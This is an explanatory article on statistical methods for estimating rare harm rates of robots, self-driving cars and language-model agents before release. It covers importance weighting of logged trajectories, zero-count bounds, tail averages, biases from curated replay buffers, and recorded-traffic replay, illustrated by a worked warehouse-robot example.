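# Estimating rare harm from model rollouts and from replayed experience: methods and their biases

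## What is being estimated, and where the trajectories come from

Pre-release harm estimation is the attempt to predict how often a new AI system will cause harm, and how severe that harm will be, before the system goes into service. Such systems include robots, self-driving cars and language models that use software tools. Counting harms after release is slow and, when the harm is injury, allows the injuries that the estimate is meant to help prevent. Evaluators therefore mostly run the new system in a simulator, use a trained model to predict what its actions would lead to, or study recordings of an earlier system.

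Estimation is hard mainly because the harms of most interest are rare. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes how a language model may answer safely throughout a small beta test, then give out dangerous information once it is handling billions of requests. For example, a failure that occurs once in 10 million requests will probably not appear in a test of 100,000, but should occur about 100 times in a billion.

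### Policies, trajectories and harm

A *policy* is the rule a system uses to choose its next action from what it has observed. In current systems the rule is usually a trained neural network that assigns probabilities to the possible actions, so the same policy can act differently in the same situation. Harm estimation usually involves two policies. The *candidate policy* is the new system, whose harm the evaluator wants to estimate. The *logging policy* is the earlier system, or mix of systems, that was running while the operator made the recordings.

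A *trajectory* is the sequence of situations, actions and outcomes in one run from start to finish. For a delivery robot it might be one trip, and for a chatbot one conversation with all its tool calls. A *rollout* is a trajectory that an evaluator makes by letting a policy act step by step in a real or simulated environment.

The probability of any particular trajectory is a product. Write $s_t$ for the situation at step $t$ and $a_t$ for the action. Then

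$$P(\text{trajectory}) = P(s_0)\,\prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\; T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, and $T$ is the environment's response, meaning the probability of each next situation given the present one and the action. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines its problem using the same components. (Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial, error and reward; the offline kind uses only a fixed set of recordings.) An evaluator who holds the candidate policy can query $\pi$ as often as the budget allows. The mix of starting situations, $P(s_0)$, and the response $T$ are properties of the environment, so the evaluator has to get them from another source, and methods differ mainly in which source they use.

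Counting harms also requires a rule that classifies each trajectory as harmful or harmless. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) gives an aviation example in which two aircraft must never be within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. A single violation at any point makes the whole trajectory harmful. The *harm rate*, $p$, is the share of trajectories that the rule classifies as harmful.

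The estimate is always a rate of harm per unit, and evaluators do not all use the same unit. A robot that injures someone in one trip out of 1,000 and makes 20 trips in a shift injures someone in about 2% of shifts. A rate per reply and a rate per conversation differ in the same way.

### A warehouse robot with a known answer

Nobody knows the exact harm rate of a real system, so this example uses an invented system whose harm rate can be calculated. A robot carries goods across a warehouse, and in 1% of its runs a person steps into its path. The old policy swerves in 2% of runs, whether or not a person is there. The new policy swerves in 50% of the runs with a person and in 2% of the others. A swerve with a person present injures that person with probability 0.2, and nothing else injures anyone.

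| | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a person in the path | 1% | 1% |
| Swerves when a person is there | 2% | 50% |
| Swerves when nobody is there | 2% | 2% |
| Swerves over all runs | 2% | 2.48% |
| Chance of injury, given a person and a swerve | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **True harm rate** | **0.00004** | **0.001** |

Multiplying the probabilities along the chain gives each policy's harm rate. The old policy's rate is 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.00004, or one injury in 25,000 runs, and the new policy's is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.001, or one in 1,000. The new policy causes injuries 25 times as often, but an engineer who compared only how often the two robots swerve would see 2% and 2.48% and probably not be concerned.

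The operator has a log of 100,000 runs under the old policy and none under the new. On average, a log of this size contains 1,000 encounters with a person, 20 swerves during them, and 4 injuries. The evaluator must use this log to estimate the new policy's injury rate, which is 0.001.

### How bad, as well as how often

A harm rate counts a bruise and a death equally. When harm comes in degrees, evaluators can add a *tail average*, which is the average harm over a stated worst fraction of trajectories. In finance and robotics it is called conditional value at risk, or CVaR. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example, restated here in terms of harm. If 4% of runs do harm of size 1, 8% do harm of size 0.5, and 88% do none, then the worst 10% consists of all the runs with harm 1 and enough of those with harm 0.5 to make up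 the other 6%. The tail average is therefore (0.04 × 1 + 0.06 × 0.5) / 0.1 = 0.7, while the average over all runs is 0.08.

*How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (2017) describes CVaR as a measure of "how bad is bad", and prefers it to the older value at risk, which gives only the threshold where the tail begins. That threshold is a poor guide to rare harm. In the warehouse, if an injury counts as 1 and a safe run as 0, the threshold for the worst 1% of runs is 0 under both policies, because each causes injuries in far fewer than 1% of runs.

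Where harm either happens or does not, the tail average has a simple form. If the harm rate is $p$ and the tail is the worst fraction $a$ of runs, then

$$\text{tail average} = \min(1,\; p/a)$$

When harm is rarer than $a$, the tail contains every harmful run and some harmless ones, so the score is $p/a$. Otherwise, every run in the tail is harmful and the score is 1. Over the worst 1% of runs, the old warehouse policy scores 0.004 and the new one 0.1. Over the worst 0.1%, they score 0.04 and 1. If the tail is smaller than 0.004% of runs, both policies score 1, so the measure no longer distinguishes them.

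For yes-or-no harm, the tail average adds no information to the harm rate, because it equals the harm rate divided by $a$ until it reaches its ceiling. Bourigault and colleagues prove more generally that whenever fewer than a fraction $a$ of runs fall short of the best possible result, any change in the ordinary average changes the tail average proportionally. The tail average is useful when severities differ and bad runs make up more than a fraction $a$ of the total.

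### Where the trajectories come from

In a *hand-built simulator*, programmers specify how the environment behaves, for example with equations for the robot's motion and rules for when a pedestrian steps out. The simulator runs the real candidate policy, which makes the same choices it would make if it met those scenes. Everything else is the programmers' prediction, including how often dangerous scenes occur.

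A *learned environment model*, also called a world model, replaces the programmers' rules with a model trained on stored experience to predict what follows an action. The policy is again real, and its surroundings are predicted. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes physics simulators from learned models by what the evaluator has to trust. A physics simulator can come with explicit assumptions about where it is valid, whereas an evaluator using a learned model relies on its training data and on how well it generalises beyond them. For example, a programmer who leaves forklifts out of a simulator can document the omission. Learned models' errors also grow over a long rollout, and the models tend to predict success or safety for actions that in fact fail, a tendency known as optimism.

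*Stored experience* means recorded trajectories, either the replay buffer from which a training program learns or the log of a deployed product. The environment and the injuries are real, but all the data was collected under an earlier policy, called the logging policy. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, points out that nobody knows the consequences of actions that policy did not take. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) accordingly treats its subject as answering counterfactual questions. An evaluator can give each recorded trajectory an importance weight, which is how many times as likely the candidate policy is as the logging policy to take the recorded actions, but weighting cannot supply trajectories that are missing from the log.

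Much current practice combines model rollouts with replayed experience. In *fixed-record replay*, the evaluator runs the candidate policy against a recording of its surroundings. The recorded people and vehicles are real, and so are the candidate's choices, but the surroundings do not respond to those choices. For example, if a new warehouse robot swerves left where the old one went straight, the person in the recording still walks as though the robot had gone straight.

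With language models, a trajectory can also combine recorded and newly generated text. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, take real conversations from an earlier OpenAI model, cut each one after a user's message, and have the candidate model write the next reply. The conversation so far and the new reply are both real, but the user's response to that reply is missing. For coding agents, which act through tools, another language model predicts what many of the tools would have returned, because running an unreleased system on live machines could cause the harm being studied.

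An evaluator can also start a trajectory in the middle. Bourigault and colleagues consider simulators and language-model workflows in which the evaluator can set up a chosen state directly and sample what happens next, without waiting for a full run to reach it. In the warehouse, that would mean placing a person in the robot's path every time. The response is as realistic as the environment that produces it, but the evaluator has fixed how often the situation occurs and must afterwards weight the results by its true frequency.

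Whatever the mixture, someone eventually has to compare its predictions with a *reference run*, meaning a run in the real environment or in a trusted simulator.

### Finding, ranking, estimating

"Testing for" a harm can mean any of three tasks, and a source of trajectories that is good enough for one can be useless for another.

*Finding failures* means producing at least one trajectory that ends in harm. Corso and colleagues call this falsification, and their definition accepts any disturbance that makes the system break the rule, however unlikely. *Estimating a rate* means computing the probability of harm when disturbances occur as often as they do in use, so it needs a believable model of those frequencies. *Ranking policies* falls between these two tasks, since the evaluator needs to order the policies correctly by their rates of harm but doesn't need accurate values for those rates.

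In the warehouse, when the evaluator places a person in front of the robot on every run, the new policy causes injuries in 10% of runs and the old one in 0.4%. This test finds failures under both policies and ranks the two correctly, but it overstates their injury rates by a factor of 100 until the evaluator multiplies by the 1% of runs in which a person normally appears. Search methods also tend to converge on a single failure, often the most likely or the most severe, as *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes. Finding the same failure repeatedly reveals little about the others.

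*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) tested how well random testing finds failures, estimates their rate and ranks agents, using a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand. The trained agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so random testing needed that many on average to find a single fall. Estimating the fall rate within a factor of three, with 95% probability, took about 510,000 episodes, more than the roughly 300,000 on which the agent had trained. Random testing also ranked agents poorly. Of the 50 versions compared, 36 had not fallen by the end of the evaluation, so an evaluator could only have chosen among those 36 blindly, although their true fall rates differed.

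A method can rank policies correctly even when its estimates are wrong, as when a simulator makes injuries ten times too common under every policy. Conversely, when two policies have similar rates, even respectable estimates, such as those within 30% of the truth, may well put a rate of 0.0010 above a rate of 0.0012. Good studies therefore report the accuracy of rankings and estimates separately. Williams and colleagues check whether they missed any new kind of failure, whether they correctly predicted that a known failure would become more or less common, and how close the predicted rate was to the actual one.

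### What a count of zero means

Evaluations of rare harm often produce no harmful runs. If the true harm rate is $p$, the probability that $n$ independent runs all finish safely is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the harm rate after $n$ safe runs is the value of $p$ that makes this probability 0.05, which gives $n \ln(1-p) \approx -2.996$. Since $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$ for small $p$, the bound is about $3/n$.

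Drug regulators have long used this rule of three for side effects that no patient in a trial has shown. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make an unseen side effect look more common than it is, as one would expect when an upper bound is read as an estimate. For language models, Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, use the same arithmetic to work out how common a failure must be for a sample to be likely to include it. With 100,000 sampled conversations, a failure needs a true rate of about 0.003% to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

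Below that level, the chance of observing a failure falls quickly. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. The probability that it appears at least once is $1 - (1 - 10^{-7})^{1{,}000{,}000}$, or about 10%. Raising that probability to 95% would take 30 million conversations. Uesato and colleagues imagine a car company for which one crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. By the rule of three, the company would need about 300 million miles without a crash before it could say with 95% confidence that the car is worth deploying.

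Estimation is only slightly easier in the warehouse example. An evaluator who tries the new policy for 1,000 real runs has a 37% chance of seeing no injury, and would then report an upper bound of 0.003 on the probability of injury. This bound is correct, but it doesn't show that the new policy is 25 times worse than the old one.

The rule holds only if the runs are independent and somebody notices every harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises readers who see a count of zero to ask how thorough the search was. If a checker misses half of all injuries at random, the bound doubles to $6/n$. The bound also applies only to the environment in which the runs took place. A million runs without harm in a simulator put a tight limit on the rate of harm in that simulator, but they don't limit the real-world rate if the simulator's programmers never had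 anyone step into the robot's path.

### Sampling error, bias and missing coverage

*Sampling error* comes from having a limited number of runs. For a rare harm, its size relative to the rate is about $1/\sqrt{np}$, where $np$ is the expected number of harms. Logs as long as the warehouse's would contain 4 injuries on average, and mostly between 1 and 8, so an estimate of the old policy's rate from one such log has a typical error of about 50%. With 100,000 runs of the new policy, the evaluator would expect 100 injuries and an error of about 10%. More runs always reduce this error, but halving it takes four times as many.

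*Bias* is error that remains no matter how many runs there are. Suppose a warehouse simulator is accurate except that people step into the robot's path in 0.5% of runs instead of 1%. The new policy's simulated harm rate is then 0.0005, while the true rate is 0.001. A million simulated runs would yield about 500 injuries and a 95% interval of roughly 0.00046 to 0.00054, which excludes the true rate. More runs would narrow the interval around the wrong value.

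Stored experience has *coverage* if it contains the situations the candidate policy will meet and the actions it will take. If the old robot had never swerved near a person, a log of any length would hold no evidence about what such a swerve does, and the evaluator could not recover the figure of 0.2. The old robot did swerve near people, but rarely. A log of only 1,000 runs has an 82% chance of containing no such swerve, and the full log of 100,000 runs contains about 20. The new policy would make about 500 in the same number of encounters, so the evaluator has to judge how dangerous those 500 would be from about 20 examples.

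## Reweighting stored trajectories to match a new policy

The warehouse operator has a log of 100,000 runs of the old robot and wants to know the injury rate of the new one. The simplest approach is to divide the number of injuries in the log by the number of runs. A log of this size contains 4 injuries on average, which gives a rate of 4/100,000 = 0.00004. This is correct for the old policy but 25 times too low for the new one. A longer log would reduce the estimate's variance but not this bias.

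### Weighting each run

Importance weighting corrects the count by letting each recorded run stand for the number of such runs that the new policy would have produced. To find that number, the evaluator divides the run's probability under the candidate policy by its probability under the logging policy. Both probabilities contain the same starting situation and the same responses from the environment, so these cancel, and only the action probabilities remain:

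$$w = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\beta(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the candidate policy and $\beta$ is the logging policy. Because of the cancellation, the evaluator doesn't have to know how often people step into the robot's path or how often a swerve injures them, since the log already reflects both. The evaluator must still know how likely the logging policy was to take each recorded action. Software can log that probability as it acts, but when people made the logged decisions, someone has to estimate it.

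Runs in the warehouse fall into four groups:

| Run | Share under old policy | Weight | Share under new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody in the path | 99% | 1 | 99% |
| Person, no swerve | 0.98% | 0.5/0.98 = 0.51 | 0.5% |
| Person, swerve, no injury | 0.016% | 0.5/0.02 = 25 | 0.4% |
| Person, swerve, injury | 0.004% | 0.5/0.02 = 25 | 0.1% |

In every row, the old share times the weight equals the new share. To estimate the harm rate, the evaluator adds up the weights of the harmful runs and divides by the number of runs:

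$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i h_i$$

where $h_i$ is 1 if run $i$ ended in harm and 0 otherwise. With 4 injuries, each counting 25 times, the estimate is 100/100,000 = 0.001, which is the true rate for the new policy.

### Right on average, wrong in most logs

The weighted estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over all the logs the operator might have collected equals the true rate. But the operator has only one log, and a log of 10,000 runs contains 0.4 injuries on average. About 67% of such logs contain no injuries and give an estimate of zero. Another 27% contain one injury and give 25/10,000 = 0.0025, which is 2.5 times the true rate. The remaining 6% contain two or more and give at least 0.005. These estimates average 0.001, the true rate, but no single log of this length can give an estimate between zero and 0.0025.

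An estimate of zero is the most likely result and also the most dangerous, because the standard error calculated from the same log is zero too. After 10,000 runs without an injury, the rule of three bounds the old policy's rate at 0.0003. No run has a weight above 25, so the new policy's rate is at most 25 times the old one's, which bounds it at 0.0075. This bound is the number to report, rather than zero.

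A log that contains some harm can still give too low an estimate. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) describes a rare event that can happen in two ways, one somewhat less likely than the other. A moderate number of samples may include only the likelier way, and the estimate then settles near the probability of that way alone, even though the other's contribution is not negligible. The paper notes that it is hard to tell when a sample is large enough to rule this out. If the new warehouse robot could also injure people by reversing, a log with a few swerving injuries and no reversing ones would give a plausible estimate that omits the risk from reversing.

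### Actions the old policy never took

If the old robot had never swerved near a person, the weighted estimate would be zero however long the log, because there would be no injury to multiply by 25. More logging helps when the log has missed such injuries by chance, but not when the old policy never takes the actions that cause them.

*Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) states that the outcome distribution cannot be estimated without bias from the log if, in situations that do occur, the candidate policy takes actions that the logging policy never takes.

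The opposite mismatch, where recorded runs contain actions the candidate policy would never take, wastes data. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that if the candidate policy is deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action in the same situation, every recorded run that departs from it even once gets a weight of zero. The evaluator may then have almost no usable runs, even if the candidate agrees with the policy that produced the data on nearly every action.

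### From a harm rate to the whole distribution

When severities differ, the evaluator needs more than a rate. Huang and colleagues estimate the whole distribution of outcomes by applying the same weights to a different count. They work with rewards; in terms of harm, let $Z_i$ be the total harm done in run $i$. The estimated share of the new policy's runs that do no more harm than $z$ is

$$\hat F(z) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\mathbf{1}\{Z_i \le z\}$$

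where the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it doesn't. Reversing the inequality gives $\hat S(z)$, the estimated share of runs that do more harm than $z$. For yes-or-no harm, $\hat S(0)$ is the weighted harm rate from before.

The tail average follows directly. Over the worst fraction $a$ of runs, it is

$$\text{tail average} = \int_0^\infty \min\!\left(\frac{\hat S(z)}{a},\,1\right)dz$$

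Suppose the four injuries in the warehouse log are three bruises of size 0.2 and one fracture of size 1. Each stands for 25 runs in 100,000, so $\hat S(z)$ is 0.001 for z below 0.2 and 0.00025 for z from 0.2 up to 1. The tail average over the worst 0.05% of runs is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. If the run with the fracture happened not to be in the log, the tail average would be 0.2, so that one run accounts for two thirds of the estimate.

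Huang and colleagues show that this sensitivity is unavoidable. The error in the tail average can be as large as the error in the estimated distribution times the largest possible harm, divided by $a$. They also prove that, for large logs, any estimator's worst-case error is at least proportional to $\frac{1}{a}\sqrt{E[w^2]/n}$. Estimating the average over a tail one-tenth the size therefore takes about a hundred times as many runs for the same guarantee.

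They also break down the variance, the average squared error of an unbiased estimate, step by step. Write $w_t$ for the ratio of action probabilities at step $t$ alone, $r_t$ for the harm done in that step, and $F_{s}(z)$ for the true probability that the harm from situation $s$ onward is at most $z$. For a single trajectory, without discounting of later steps,

$$V_t\big[\hat F_{s_t}(z)\big] = \underbrace{E_t\big[V_t[w_t F_{s_t,a_t}(z)\mid s_t]\big]}_{\text{choice of action}} + \underbrace{E_t\big[w_t^2\,V_{t+1}[\hat F_{s_{t+1}}(z-r_t)\mid s_t,a_t]\big]}_{\text{everything afterwards}} + \underbrace{V_t\big[F_{s_t}(z)\big]}_{\text{situation reached}}$$

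The formula is recursive because its middle term contains the variance of all later steps, multiplied by the square of the current ratio. The same formula holds with $S$ in place of $F$. In the warehouse example, the variance per run of the estimated injury rate is about 0.025. Whether a person is there contributes 0.0001, and whether the old robot swerves contributes 0.0049. The other 0.02, or 80%, comes from whether a swerve injures anyone, because the squared weight multiplies the variance of that outcome by 625.

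An evaluator can estimate the rate of harm by adding up the weights of the harmful runs, or by adding up the weights of the harmless runs and subtracting from 1, but the two estimates have different errors. In the 100,000-run log, the typical error is 0.0005 for the direct count of injuries and 0.00097 for the subtraction, which is nearly as large as the rate itself. Huang and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated task in which an agent walks along a cliff, where estimating $S$ gave far better tail averages than estimating $F$. Weighted shares can also exceed 1. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$ prevents that, but introduces a bias that disappears as the log grows.

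### Long trajectories

The warehouse robot makes only one decision per run that matters, but a real delivery trip contains hundreds, and the run's weight is the product of one ratio per decision. Suppose the old policy turns left or right with equal probability at every step, while the new one turns left 60% of the time. Each step then multiplies the weight by 1.2 or 0.8. These average 1, so a run's weight also averages 1. But a left turn and a right turn together multiply the weight by 0.96, so a typical weight shrinks to 0.13 after 100 steps and 0.017 after 200. A few runs with very large weights keep the average at 1. The average squared weight, which drives the variance, grows by 4% a step and reaches about 50 after 100 steps and 2,550 after 200.

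*Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2020) proves that, under fairly general conditions, a trajectory's weighted result converges to zero as the trajectory gets longer, even though the expected value stays correct. The variance grows at least exponentially with length. In harm estimation, this means that most logs give too low a rate, and occasionally one gives a rate that is far too high.

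Language models are an extreme case because every token (a word or part of a word) is an action. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026), which covers training these models on text generated by their earlier versions, describes how small shifts in each token's probability multiply until a few samples dominate the rest.

Differences in trajectory length also distort the estimate. *State Relevance for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Shen, Ma and colleagues, 2021) shows that longer runs tend to get smaller weights because their weights are products of more ratios. In a typical log, a crash that ends a run early therefore counts for too much compared with harm that builds up over a long run.

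*Per-step weighting* multiplies the harm at each step only by the ratios up to that step, since a collision at step 10 doesn't depend on how the robot steers at step 90. In the left-right example, this lowers the average squared weight for a collision at step 10 from 50 to 1.5. The reduction is very small for a collision at step 95, so the method helps least with harms that come late.

Per-step weighting does not always reduce variance. Liu and colleagues construct two-step problems in which it increases the variance, in one case from 0.12 to 0.24, because the weighted results of different steps can rise and fall together. They also analyse *stationary weighting*, which replaces the product with a single ratio, calculated as how often the new policy is in a given situation and takes a given action, divided by how often the old one does. If those ratios are bounded, the variance grows only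 with the square of the trajectory's length. However, the evaluator has to estimate how often the new policy will be in each situation, and errors in that estimate bias the result. Both methods estimate the average of harms added up over steps, but not the distribution of total harm per run, which the tail average requires.

*State-based weighting* drops the ratios from situations where the choice of action doesn't affect the outcome. If a warehouse trip has 100 steps and the choice of action matters only in the 3 when a person is nearby, the evaluator keeps 3 ratios. Bossens and Thomas (2022), in *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling*, show that the upper bound on the variance then grows exponentially with the number of steps kept rather than with the full length of the trajectory. The bias equals the covariance between the dropped ratios and the rest of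 the estimate. Shen and colleagues prove that it is zero if the evaluator drops only situations where the action doesn't matter, and that dropping others causes bias.

For rare harm, the weak point is deciding which ratios to drop. The methods in both papers use the log to infer which situations matter, for example by checking whether different actions led to different outcomes there. But if the log contains few injuries, swerving near a person may look as harmless as driving straight on. An evaluator who then drops the ratio for that step changes the weight from 25 back to 1 and gets the same estimate as plain counting, 0.00004. It would be safer to rely on knowledge of the task and keep the ratio for every step near a person. Another common remedy, doubly robust estimation, uses a learned model to reduce the variance.

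### Effective sample size

Evaluators need a way to tell when weights have become too uneven to trust. The usual measure is the effective sample size, which is meant to express how many runs of the new policy would give as precise an estimate as the weighted log does:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size equals the number of runs, $n$, when all the weights are equal, and falls to about 1 when one run has nearly all the weight. In the left-right example, 100,000 logged trips have an effective size of about 2,000 if each trip is 100 steps long, and about 40 if each is 200 steps long.

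Reweighting can leave a very small effective sample even when each trajectory has only two decisions. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, evaluated a learned policy for prescribing drugs after a stroke, using Korean records of 44,894 patients with two decision points each. The effective sample size was 93.6 patients, or 0.21%, against a commonly recommended minimum of 10%. The largest single weight was 9.8 × 10¹⁴. Rhee ruled out weighting as the main method and instead used one that fits a model of the outcomes.

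When harm is rare, a high effective sample size is weak evidence that an estimate is reliable, though a low one is still a good reason for suspicion. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, observe that the formula uses only the weights and ignores the quantity being estimated. In their example of two identical policies, every weight is 1 and the effective size is always $n$, but the relative error in the probability of an event grows without limit as the event gets rarer. The formula gives the warehouse log's 100,000 runs an effective size of about 89,000, because almost all of them have a weight of 1. For estimating injuries, however, they are only as informative as about 4,000 runs of the new policy, since that is how many it would take to see 4 injuries.

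Elvira and colleagues suggest multiplying each run's weight by the harm in that run before applying the formula. If harm is recorded as yes or no, only the harmful runs count. The warehouse log scores 4 on this version, which is a fair summary of how much evidence it contains.

None of this detects missing coverage. *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) lists three signs of healthy weights: an effective sample size close to $n$, a narrow confidence interval, and an average weight close to 1. If the old robot never swerved near people, the warehouse log would look healthier by these measures than the log that gives the right answer, with an effective sample size of 99.7% of $n$, an interval of zero width, and an average weight of 0.995.

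However, the average weight falls short of 1 by the share of the new policy's runs that the log cannot represent, here the 0.5% in which the robot swerves near a person. If all of those runs caused an injury, the rate would be 0.005, so the evaluator can report that the true rate lies between 0 and 0.005, apart from sampling error. In practice, a shortfall this small is easy to miss, because with 10,000 runs of the robot that did sometimes swerve, chance alone would typically move the average weight by 0.003.

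### What the log leaves out

So far we have assumed that the log is a complete record of what the old policy did, but real logs are usually incomplete. Importance weights correct only for the difference between the two policies, not for runs that someone removed because of how they ended.

Human supervision prevents harm that would otherwise be recorded. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles that the company's self-driving cars drove around Phoenix, nearly all with a trained operator ready to take over. The cars had 18 contacts with other road users or objects. When the company simulated what would have happened without the operators' interventions, it found 29 more, including 5 of the 8 contacts severe enough to set off an airbag. Counting only the recorded contacts would therefore have underestimated the total for cars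 without operators by a factor of about 2.6. The 29 simulated contacts depend on a model of how other drivers would have reacted, and the paper calls such simulations informative but not definitive. Still, counting every takeover as a collision would be much less accurate, because more than 99.9% of takeovers led to no contact in simulation.

Human takeovers can also make the weights wrong. If the log doesn't record who was in control, the evaluator will divide by the old policy's probability for an action that a human chose. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, recommends recording autonomous driving, intervention and resumed autonomy separately, along with the action the policy proposed and the action the robot carried out.

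Some testing procedures discard trials in which harm occurs. *AutoEval* (2025), an automated system for testing robot arms, re-runs any trial in which a hard collision makes a motor fail, and reports only trials without such failures. This is sensible for measuring how often the robot completes its task, but if hard collisions are the harm being estimated, the estimated rate will be too low.

Reweighting a dataset with no unsafe runs gives a harm estimate of exactly zero for any policy. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, describe how such data arises when people halt a robot just before it collides. The last recorded situation is still safe, but the robot's momentum would have carried it into the obstacle. They tested how such data affects learning a safe policy, which is a different problem from evaluating one but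 relies on the same evidence. Six existing methods, trained on data without violations, each produced safe policies in 0 to 3 of 17 simulated tasks. Their own method did better by adding a written description of what counts as unsafe and a learned model to generate the missing violations.

Missing outcomes tend to bias the estimate in the same direction. Rhee had to leave out about 4,900 patients whose condition three months after the stroke was unknown, and their strokes had been more severe on average than those of the remaining patients.

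Other kinds of curation can bias the estimated failure rate in either direction. *FailPoint-X* (2026), a collection of robot failures, takes a fixed quota from each configuration, 5 for training and 8 for testing. A robot that fails once in ten attempts and one that fails once in a thousand can contribute the same number of failures, so the share of failures in the data is not a failure rate and can't be used to rank the two robots.

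Logs of human decisions can mislead even when they are complete, because people choose actions for reasons that also affect the outcome. In Rhee's stroke records, sicker patients received more intensive treatment and also had worse outcomes. A standard evaluation showed a statistically significant improvement of the learned policy over the doctors, but the improvement was no longer distinguishable from zero after Rhee subtracted the part of the outcome that the patients' initial condition predicted. The bias favoured the new policy here, but it could have gone the other way with a different pattern of treatment.

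A replay buffer, which stores the runs a training program learns from, distorts the record because its space is limited and the simplest rule is to delete the oldest runs first. Suppose an early version of the warehouse robot swerved in 30% of its encounters with people and caused 60 injuries in 100,000 runs, and a later version caused 4 in the next 100,000. While the buffer holds both sets, the evaluator can treat them as coming from one mixed policy that swerved in 16% of encounters. Each injury then has a weight of 0.5/0.16 = 3.125, and the estimate is 64 × 3.125 / 200,000 = 0.001, with a typical error of 12.5%. (Elvira and colleagues note that such mixture weights do better than weighting each run by the policy that produced it, which here would give an error of 26%.) Once the buffer has deleted the early runs, the estimate is still right on average, but the typical error rises to 50%.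 If the later version had learned never to swerve near people, deletion would remove the only evidence of what a swerve does, and the estimate would drop to zero. Plain counting does worse, since it gives only the injury rate of the remaining runs, which falls as the early runs are deleted.

Many training programs also replay some stored runs more often than others, favouring those that the model predicted badly. Injuries are rare and the model predicts them badly at first, so runs with injuries are drawn too often. If the program draws a run with an injury 50 times as often as any other, 100,000 draws from the warehouse log contain about 200 injuries instead of 4. An evaluator who counts harm in those draws gets a rate 50 times too high, with or without importance weights. To correct this, the evaluator can count each stored run once or divide each draw's count by the probability of drawing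 that run. The bias can also reverse during training. Once the model predicts injuries well, the program draws runs with injuries less often than other runs, and the same count comes out too low.

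## Replaying recorded traffic around a new driving system

Fixed-record replay needs no importance weights because the evaluator runs the candidate policy itself. In driving, the candidate controls one vehicle from a recording, and all other road users move exactly as recorded.

Write $c_t$ for the position and speed of the tested car at step $t$, and $o_t$ for those of everyone else. On a real road, what the others do next depends on both, but in replay it is simply the next entry in the recording:

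$$\text{road: } o_{t+1} \sim T(\cdot \mid o_t, c_t) \qquad\qquad \text{replay: } o_{t+1} = o_{t+1}^{\text{recorded}}$$

If the candidate drives exactly as the recorded car did, replay is exactly right. Errors can arise as soon as it drives differently.

Replay takes few resources and is repeatable. In *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction*, Yadav and Meisen (2026) train their driving model among simulated cars that react to it, but test it in replay. They chose replay because a test among simulated drivers would partly measure how good those drivers are.

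### How replay invents crashes and hides them

Suppose the recorded car drove down a street at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), with another car 20 metres behind it at the same speed. The candidate is more cautious and drives at 13 metres per second. In replay, the car behind keeps to its recorded speed, so the gap shrinks by 2 metres every second and the car hits the candidate from behind after 10 seconds. An attentive driver would have slowed down, so this crash is an artifact of the replay.

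Suppose the candidate drifts halfway into the next lane and back. On a real road, a driver alongside might swerve away and hit a cyclist. In the recording, that driver goes straight on, so the evaluator sees a safe run unless the two cars touch. Replay can never produce a new crash between two other road users, because the recording fixes both of their paths.

Replay can also hide a failure when another driver was courteous in the recording. If a driver on a motorway made room for the recorded car to merge, the candidate gets the same gap however it behaves, and Yadav and Meisen warn that a system can learn to wait passively for such gaps. On a real road the gap might not open. *ReactDrive* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the same lane change is safe if the car alongside slows down but ends in a collision if it keeps its speed.

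In *SimNet*, Bergamini, Ye and colleagues (2021) found both kinds of error when testing one planner (the part of a driving system that chooses the car's path), which they had trained to imitate human drivers. They tested it in replay, and then in traffic controlled by a neural network trained on 1,000 hours of recordings. Other cars rear-ended the planner's car 60 times in replay, compared with 2 times when the network controlled the traffic. However, replay showed only 32 cases of the planner being too passive, compared with 124 in the network's traffic.

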